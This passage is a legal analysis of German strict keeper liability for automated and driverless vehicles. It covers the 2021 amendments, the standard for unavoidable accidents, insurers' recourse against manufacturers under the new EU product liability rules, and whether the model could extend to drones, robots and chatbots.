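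Slow shuttles needed a separate amendment because § 8 StVG exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from keeper liability. With no driver to hold liable either, a victim would have had no claim under the StVG. Parliament therefore removed the exemption for vehicles in autonomous operation. The exemption still applies when a person is driving, so if an employee steers a slow shuttle back to the depot by hand and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to prove fault.

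### Why Parliament added no new liability rule

The government proposed no changes to the basic arrangement beyond these adjustments. A working group called "Digitaler Neustart" (digital restart), set up by the state justice ministers in 2015, had already examined the question. Eva Lux of North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry summarised its findings for the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag. The group saw no need for a new strict liability covering makers and operators of all autonomous systems. For driverless vehicles, it concluded that § 7, compulsory insurance and the direct claim against the insurer already prevented unfair gaps.

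The consumer federation vzbv disagreed, as it had in 2017. At the transport committee's hearing on 3 May 2021, the Green member Stefan Gelbhaar noted that the federation considered the existing liability rules insufficient and had proposed new ones. He asked its representative, Marion Jungbluth, to explain the proposals and why she wanted separate rules for private cars, given that the bill was aimed mainly at public transport (Bundestag, *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung*, 2021).

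The lawyer Stefan Hessel told the same hearing that the bill was suitable for trials and practical operation but left basic questions open for widespread private use. He was mainly discussing cybersecurity, data protection and ethics, but the distinction between these uses also matters for liability. In 2017 critics objected that private keepers would pay for software flaws they could not influence. That objection will arise again if families buy driverless cars, but it is weaker for a bus company that selects the vehicles and routes, arranges maintenance and supervision, and earns money from the service.

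The committee recommended the amended bill with the votes of the CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP. The AfD and the Left Party voted against it, and the Greens abstained.

At the Goslar congress, Martin Stadler, head of insurance law at the insurer Allianz, defended keeper liability. He compared a job applicant rejected by an AI system with a child injured by an AI-controlled car. The child already has an easily provable claim under § 7, so in his view the EU's 2022 proposals on liability for AI and for defective products offered accident victims nothing better. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at the Humboldt University in Berlin, argued that liability should follow control. Since manufacturers increasingly determine how their products behave after sale, he would eventually replace keeper liability with strict manufacturer liability. Like Stadler, however, he wanted victims of the vehicles that the 2021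 act permits to claim under the present system during the transition, because it gives them a single, familiar place to claim.

### Whether the keeper should also be liable like a driver

Schwartz (2024), in a book on liability for accidents with self-driving vehicles, examines whether § 18 could apply to the keeper by analogy. If it did, the keeper would take the missing driver's place and have to rebut a presumption of fault in the driving.

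One argument for the analogy is that the system now does what the driver used to do. If a human driver cuts a corner, the victim has claims against both keeper and driver, and the driver's mistake also counts against them when a court divides the damage between two vehicles under § 17. It would be odd if the same manoeuvre had milder consequences because software performed it.

But a German court may normally use an analogy only to fill a gap that Parliament did not intend. In explaining the change to § 8, the federal government expressly noted that driverless vehicles would involve no driver's liability. It then ensured only that the keeper was liable, so the gap appears to be deliberate.

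The case against the analogy is stronger, partly because the analogy would add little for victims. They would have a second claim against the same keeper, for the same harm and under the same caps, and unlike the claim under § 7, it would fail if the keeper disproved fault. Under § 17, courts must already consider how far each vehicle caused the damage in a collision. If a driverless van turns across the path of an oncoming car, a court can treat the bad turn as an increase in the van's operational risk without assuming a fictional driver.

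Lux told the congress about a different proposal that the Bundesrat had supported, which was to bring the technical supervisor into the liability system of the StVG. If Parliament followed the model of § 18, the supervisor would have to disprove fault. This would help victims, who cannot see what happened in the control room. However, a supervisor looks after several vehicles and acts mainly when one of them signals a need for help, and so is less likely to have caused an accident than a driver at the wheel. A presumption of fault would therefore be harsher on the supervisor.

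### Whether "unavoidable" means unavoidable for a human

The other dispute concerns § 17(3), which gives one keeper a defence against another if the accident was an unavoidable event, meaning one that even an ideal driver could not have prevented. Because a driverless vehicle may react faster than any human, the question is whether the standard should be an ideal human or an ideal machine.

A shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop once it brakes hard, at 8 m/s². If a van pulls out and stops 20 metres ahead, a human driver who takes one second to react travels another 14 metres before braking and hits the van. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds travels only about 3 metres before braking and stops in time.

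Now suppose the shuttle takes a full second and hits the van. By the human standard, the accident was unavoidable, so the shuttle's keeper pays nothing and can recover all of the shuttle's damage. By the machine standard, the defence fails and the court has to divide the damage. The van's driver made the main mistake, so the shuttle's keeper might bear only a fifth of the total. If each vehicle has €10,000 of damage, the shuttle's keeper would owe €2,000 and recover €8,000.

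The wording of § 17(3) favours the human standard, because it refers to the care taken by the keeper and the driver. Courts also have long experience with the human standard, and it does not penalise a keeper for using a vehicle with quicker reactions. But the federal government justified driverless vehicles partly by their faster reactions, so it would be inconsistent to excuse such a vehicle for reacting no faster than a person.

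A machine standard must specify which machine the vehicle is compared with. If courts compared each vehicle with the best one on the market, a keeper's position would worsen with every new model. If they compared it with a faultless vehicle of the same type, they would mostly be asking whether it had a defect, and § 17(3) already denies the defence in that case. A pure machine standard could also excuse the keeper for an accident that an ordinary driver would have avoided, since a human may understand a wave from a road worker that no current system can interpret. It seems sensible to keep the human standard as a minimum and to expect more only where the approved type of vehicle can do more.

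Neither dispute affects an injured pedestrian or cyclist, who can rely on § 7.

### The justice ministry's draft of October 2026

A draft by Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig would double the ordinary caps to €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, to make up for inflation since 2007, according to idowa's *Verkehrsunfälle* (2026). The minimum insurance cover would rise to €15 million for injury, €2.5 million for property damage and €100,000 for pure financial loss. Existing policies with lower cover would adjust automatically. Most policies already exceed the present minimum, but the ministry thinks premiums could rise moderately.

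The new ordinary caps would equal the present special caps for automated and driverless vehicles. Unless Parliament also raised the special caps, they would have no effect, and lawyers would no longer need to argue about whether a system or a tyre caused the damage. The same caps would then apply to victims of human drivers and victims of automated systems, as the Bundesrat wanted in 2017. But ADAC's argument for setting the special caps higher, that there is often no negligent driver to sue, would still hold.

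The draft would also change the rules for leased vehicles, which could matter to operators that lease their fleets. At present, a leasing company that owns a damaged vehicle but is not its keeper can recover its full loss from the other side, even if the leased vehicle contributed to the accident. If the damage is €10,000 and both sides are equally responsible, the leasing company receives €10,000, and the other side has to try to recover €5,000 from the lessee or the driver. A driverless vehicle has no driver to pursue. The draft would treat the leasing company like a keeper, so it would receive only €5,000.

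## Recovering the cost from manufacturers, and the arrangement as a model

After compensating the victim, the keeper's insurer can seek to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect in the vehicle caused the accident. Parliament relied on such claims in 2017, when it decided against making manufacturers strictly liable for automated driving. How well they work determines how much of the cost of software errors keepers bear through their premiums. The same question arises for robots and other autonomous systems, whose keepers would often have just as little influence on the software.

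### How an insurer recovers what it has paid

Suppose an automated car hits a cyclist it failed to detect, causing €240,000 in damages. The keeper's insurer pays the cyclist. If the driving system was defective, the manufacturer was also liable, and the cyclist could have claimed the full amount from either the keeper or the manufacturer. Section 426 of the Civil Code divides the cost between the two according to their responsibility. Section 86 of the Insurance Contract Act then transfers the keeper's claim against the manufacturer to the insurer, up to the amount it has paid.

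To enforce this claim, the insurer must prove that the car was less safe than the public was entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury. The insurer does not have to show how or when the defect arose, according to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, 2018). But showing that the system was driving is not enough, because even a reasonably safe system sometimes makes mistakes.

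If the insurer proves the defect but the keeper ignored a software update that would have reduced the danger, a court might assign a quarter of the responsibility to the keeper, and the insurer would then recover €180,000. If the insurer cannot prove the defect, it bears the full €240,000, and the keeper may lose part of their no-claims discount because of an error they could not have prevented.

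German motor insurers have little practice with claims against manufacturers. Human error causes more than 90% of accidents, so insurers have rarely had a reason to investigate the vehicle itself. Most of their recourse claims are against their own customers, for breaking the terms of the policy.

### Why insurers might not seek recourse

Pütz and colleagues examined the StVG as amended in 2017 and the product liability and insurance rules, provision by provision. They asked whether the framework protects victims, places the cost on the party responsible, and does so cheaply. They had no body of recourse claims to study, so their findings about insurers are predictions based on the law and insurers' economic interests.

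They considered victims well protected, except in very large accidents. In the costliest motor liability case on record, a car collided with a train, which derailed and hit another train. Ten people died, about 80 were injured, and the insured loss was about €30 million. If an automated system had caused the crash instead of a careless driver, the victims would have had to sue the manufacturer for any damages above the liability caps.

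The study found two barriers to shifting the cost to the manufacturer. The first is a lack of knowledge. Insurers employ people who can assess ordinary accidents, but proving a software defect takes engineers, lawyers and vehicle data. An insurer that cannot estimate its chances of winning may not sue.

The other barrier is that insurers would lose premium income if manufacturers regularly paid for accidents, because keepers would need less motor insurance. The keeper cannot force the insurer to claim against the manufacturer, because a motor liability policy covers defending against claims, not bringing them.

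This second argument is weaker for a single insurer than for the industry. An insurer that recovers €180,000 keeps the money, while any fall in premiums also affects its competitors. The prospect of lower premiums would therefore deter insurers mainly if they acted together or if one had a very large market share. However, Pütz and colleagues point out that insurers and manufacturers may both prefer the present system, because it preserves the insurers' business and spares manufacturers direct claims.

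Even successful recourse costs money, because two companies handle the same loss in turn. To simplify recourse, the study proposed that the law presume a defect whenever a vehicle crashes in automated mode. The manufacturer would then have to prove another cause, such as poor maintenance. The study also proposed requiring insurers to seek recourse for their customers, further raising the caps on the keeper's liability, and removing several limits from the Product Liability Act.

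### Whether it matters who pays in the end

Christian Armbrüster, in *The Future of Motor Liability and Insurance for Automated and Autonomous Driving*, sees no fundamental shift from motor liability to product liability. He thinks the core aim is to protect victims, and that strict keeper liability with compulsory insurance does this comprehensively and efficiently. He expects recourse against manufacturers to become more important, but argues that car keepers bear the cost either way, through insurance premiums or a higher purchase price.

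Pütz and colleagues reply that this is true only of keepers as a group, since an individual keeper can still lose a no-claims discount. It also matters who bears the risk that accidents cost more than expected, because an insurer can raise next year's premium but a manufacturer cannot charge more for a car it has already sold. Above all, they argue that a manufacturer who pays for accidents has to charge more for an unreliable car, and so has a reason to test it better before selling it.

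Software errors might cause €5 million of damage a year in one car model and €20 million in another, with 100,000 cars of each in use. If the manufacturers pay, the cost is €50 a year per car for the safer model and €200 for the other. If insurers pay and spread the cost evenly, every keeper pays €125 a year, and the safer model loses its price advantage.

In practice, the difference would be smaller, because German insurers already group car models by claims record when they set premiums. Some of the extra cost would therefore reach buyers of the worse model even without recourse. But premiums rise only after accidents have happened, and they influence the manufacturer only if buyers compare them. Armbrüster's argument is convincing on compensation, but recourse still matters for safety incentives.

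### What the reform of product liability changes

The EU has since adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which makes several of the changes proposed in the study. The Bundestag has passed Germany's implementing act. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the vote for 8 October 2026, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported the adoption that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes the act as the first comprehensive revision since 1989 and says it applies from 9 December 2026.

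The Directive covers only products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to a correction in the EU's official journal, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). An automated car sold in November 2026 therefore remains under the old law, and insurers will have to work with both sets of rules for many years. But because software is now a product in its own right, an insurer might argue that the new rules apply to an update issued in 2027 even if the car itself falls under the old law.

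The reform removes many, but not all, of the old limits on recourse. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the medical technology association BVMed, lists the end of the liability caps among the changes. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) adds the end of the €500 excess and the new liability for updates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries caused by the same defect | Capped at €85 million in total | No cap |
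| First €500 of property damage | Not recoverable | Recoverable |
| Faulty or missing updates | Manufacturer could argue that the car was sound when sold | Manufacturer can be liable while it controls the software |
| Other people's business property | Not covered | Not covered if used only for business |
| Damage to the defective car itself | Not covered | Not covered |
| Defects that nobody could have detected | Manufacturer not liable | Manufacturer not liable, under the government's bill |

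Gerhard Wagner, the Berlin law professor who wants liability to follow control, calls the rule on business property absurd in his written statement on the bill to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). If a defective car hits a private car and a delivery van, only the private car's owner can use the Product Liability Act. The van's owner has to sue the manufacturer for fault under the Civil Code, as does an insurer that has paid for the van. Wagner doubts that EU law would let Germany change this.

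He is less worried about the defence that a defect was undetectable, which the consumer federation vzbv criticised in 2017. He knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it successfully. That could change with driving software because, as Pütz and colleagues noted, there are few established standards for what adequate testing would have revealed.

### Disclosure and proof

The new rules on evidence address the insurers' lack of knowledge more directly. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The insurer could then obtain test results or internal reports about similar failures, in addition to the data recorded under § 63a. The manufacturer can likewise demand evidence from the claimant, for example on whether the keeper installed updates.

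Wagner notes several restrictions on the right to disclosure. It applies only once a lawsuit is under way, so an insurer has to sue before it can find out how strong its case is. He thinks this matters little, because the prospect of a court order gives manufacturers a reason to disclose earlier. The right does not extend to public authorities, so an insurer could not use it to get the approval files of the Federal Motor Transport Authority. It also seems not to apply when the claim rests on the Civil Code instead of the Product Liability Act, which again affects the van. To protect trade secrets, Wagner would like courts and neutral experts to be able to examine confidential material without showing it to the other side, but German civil procedure does not yet provide for this.

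The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. The court must presume one if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

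This does not presume a defect after every crash in automated mode. If a car steers into a bridge pillar on a dry, empty road, the malfunction is obvious. If it brakes slightly too late for a child who runs out between parked cars, the insurer still has to show that a safe system would have stopped in time. Wagner points out that the wording on safety rules is also contradictory, because one provision treats a breach as a defect and another only as grounds for presuming one. The European Court of Justice will have to decide whether a manufacturer can still argue that a car that breached the rules was safe.

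Recourse against foreign manufacturers should become easier, because importers and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable too. Wagner warns that these representatives often have little money, and suggests compulsory insurance for them. However, the reform does not oblige motor insurers to seek recourse.

### When one software error affects a whole fleet

A faulty software update can cause the same accident in many places at once, while a human driver's mistake usually causes only one. Suppose an update leads to 40 crashes with €3 million in injury damages each, or €120 million in total. The keeper's liability cap of €10 million applies to each accident separately, so the victims can recover the full amount from the keepers' insurers.

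Under the old €85 million cap on the manufacturer's liability, the insurers would have had to bear at least €35 million of the €120 million themselves. Pütz and colleagues warned of this in 2018. Under the new rules, the insurers can recover the full €120 million if they prove the defect and the manufacturer can pay.

Insurance works best when accidents are independent, because good luck in one place then offsets bad luck in another. Identical software weakens that effect. If the 40 cars belong to private keepers, the losses may at least be spread across many insurers. If they belong to one robotaxi company, a single insurer may have to pay for all the losses before it can seek reimbursement from the manufacturer.

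### What the EU considered for AI in general

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed something close to keeper liability for AI systems in general. Operators of high-risk systems listed in an annex would have been strictly liable, except for force majeure, and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. The proposed caps were €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage, well below the German caps for automated driving.

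The proposal differed from the StVG mainly in who counted as an operator. Operators included the person who uses and benefits from a system, much like a keeper, and the company that continuously shapes the system's features and supplies its data and support. A car manufacturer that keeps updating its driving software could fall into the second group. The proposal would therefore have made the party that controls the software directly liable, whereas under § 7 that party bears the cost only through recourse.

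The Commission did not adopt this model. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive kept liability based on fault and would have given claimants access to evidence and presumptions of causation. The proposal mattered less for road accidents than for harm that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination by a recruitment system. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, which Wagner considers the right decision. By September 2026 the EU was discussing liability for AI again, according to heise online's *Schäden durch KI* (2026).

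### How Parliament reused keeper liability for e-scooters

The German e-scooter law of 2026 shows when Parliament is willing to extend keeper liability, even though it concerns vehicles steered by people, not autonomous ones. The federal government pointed out that the number of people involved in accidents with scooters and similar vehicles rose from 5,860 in 2021 to 12,509 in 2024. Rented scooters made up about a fifth of all scooters but caused about 40% of the harm to third parties, which strengthened the case for making rental firms pay.

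The extension was also easy to carry out. Scooters already had insurance and plates, so Parliament only had to add an exception to § 8. Parliament included self-balancing vehicles such as Segways, partly because an existing legal definition covered them together with scooters.

The traffic law congress of 2022 had recommended including slow work vehicles too. The government objected that accidents had not risen and that the change would create considerable bureaucracy, because many slow work machines and forklifts are exempt from compulsory insurance. An autonomous warehouse robot would raise similar difficulties. Parliament would have to decide on insurance and identification as well as liability, and might want to see accident figures first. For scooters, the process took seven years from their admission to the roads.

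### Which other systems keeper liability would suit

German law already has a similar arrangement for drones. It treats them as aircraft, so their keepers are strictly liable and must carry insurance, and operators of most drones must register and mark them. If an autonomous delivery drone falls on a parked car, the car's owner can look for the keeper's number on the drone and doesn't have to find out whether the software or the weather caused the fall.

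Keeper liability is harder to apply to ground robots. The firm operating a delivery robot on a pavement decides where it runs and earns money from it, so the firm could serve as its keeper. But an injured pedestrian has to be able to identify that firm, which requires a register or at least a plate. A robot that stays in a factory may need neither, because anyone it injures will usually know who runs the site.

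The lack of past loss data is a smaller obstacle. Insurers covered e-scooters from the start, and Parliament set the higher caps for automated driving in 2017 without any accident data. Insurers can start with cautious premiums and adjust them. This is harder when the machines vary widely, because insurers can learn little from vacuum cleaner claims about the risk of a robot that lifts patients.

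Chatbots and other software systems pose a more basic problem. The same model may serve millions of people through many companies, so it is unclear whether the user, the company offering the service or the developer should count as the keeper. Much of the harm these systems can cause, such as defamation or savings lost through bad advice, also falls outside § 7.

Product liability does not close this gap either. Wagner explains that the new Directive still does not treat information as a product, so someone who follows a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice and falls ill has no claim under it. He agrees with this exclusion because a test for product defects cannot balance freedom of information against the protection of personality rights. For violations of those rights, he prefers the ordinary fault-based law of the Civil Code. Strict keeper liability would raise the same concern, since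 a company would have to pay regardless of whether what its system published was lawful.

The strongest argument against extending keeper liability to robots in general is that keepers do not control the software. According to Pütz and colleagues, the keeper of a fully autonomous vehicle can influence its risk only by maintaining it and installing updates. Herbert Zech, another Berlin law professor, argued in *Liability for AI* (2021) that liability rules should take into account who can control a risk, and that social insurance might be used where nobody can clearly assign that control. On this view, keeper liability suits a firm that chooses its robots, decides where they work and can withdraw them after a near miss. It suits a family with a household robot less well, unless an insurer pays and can recover the cost from the manufacturer.

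Some manufacturers may become keepers themselves. Pütz and colleagues observed that carmakers were moving from selling cars towards offering transport services, and that some had said they would pay for accidents caused by their automated vehicles. If a manufacturer operates its own robotaxis, § 7 already makes the company that controls the software strictly liable, so no separate keeper has to recover the cost from it.
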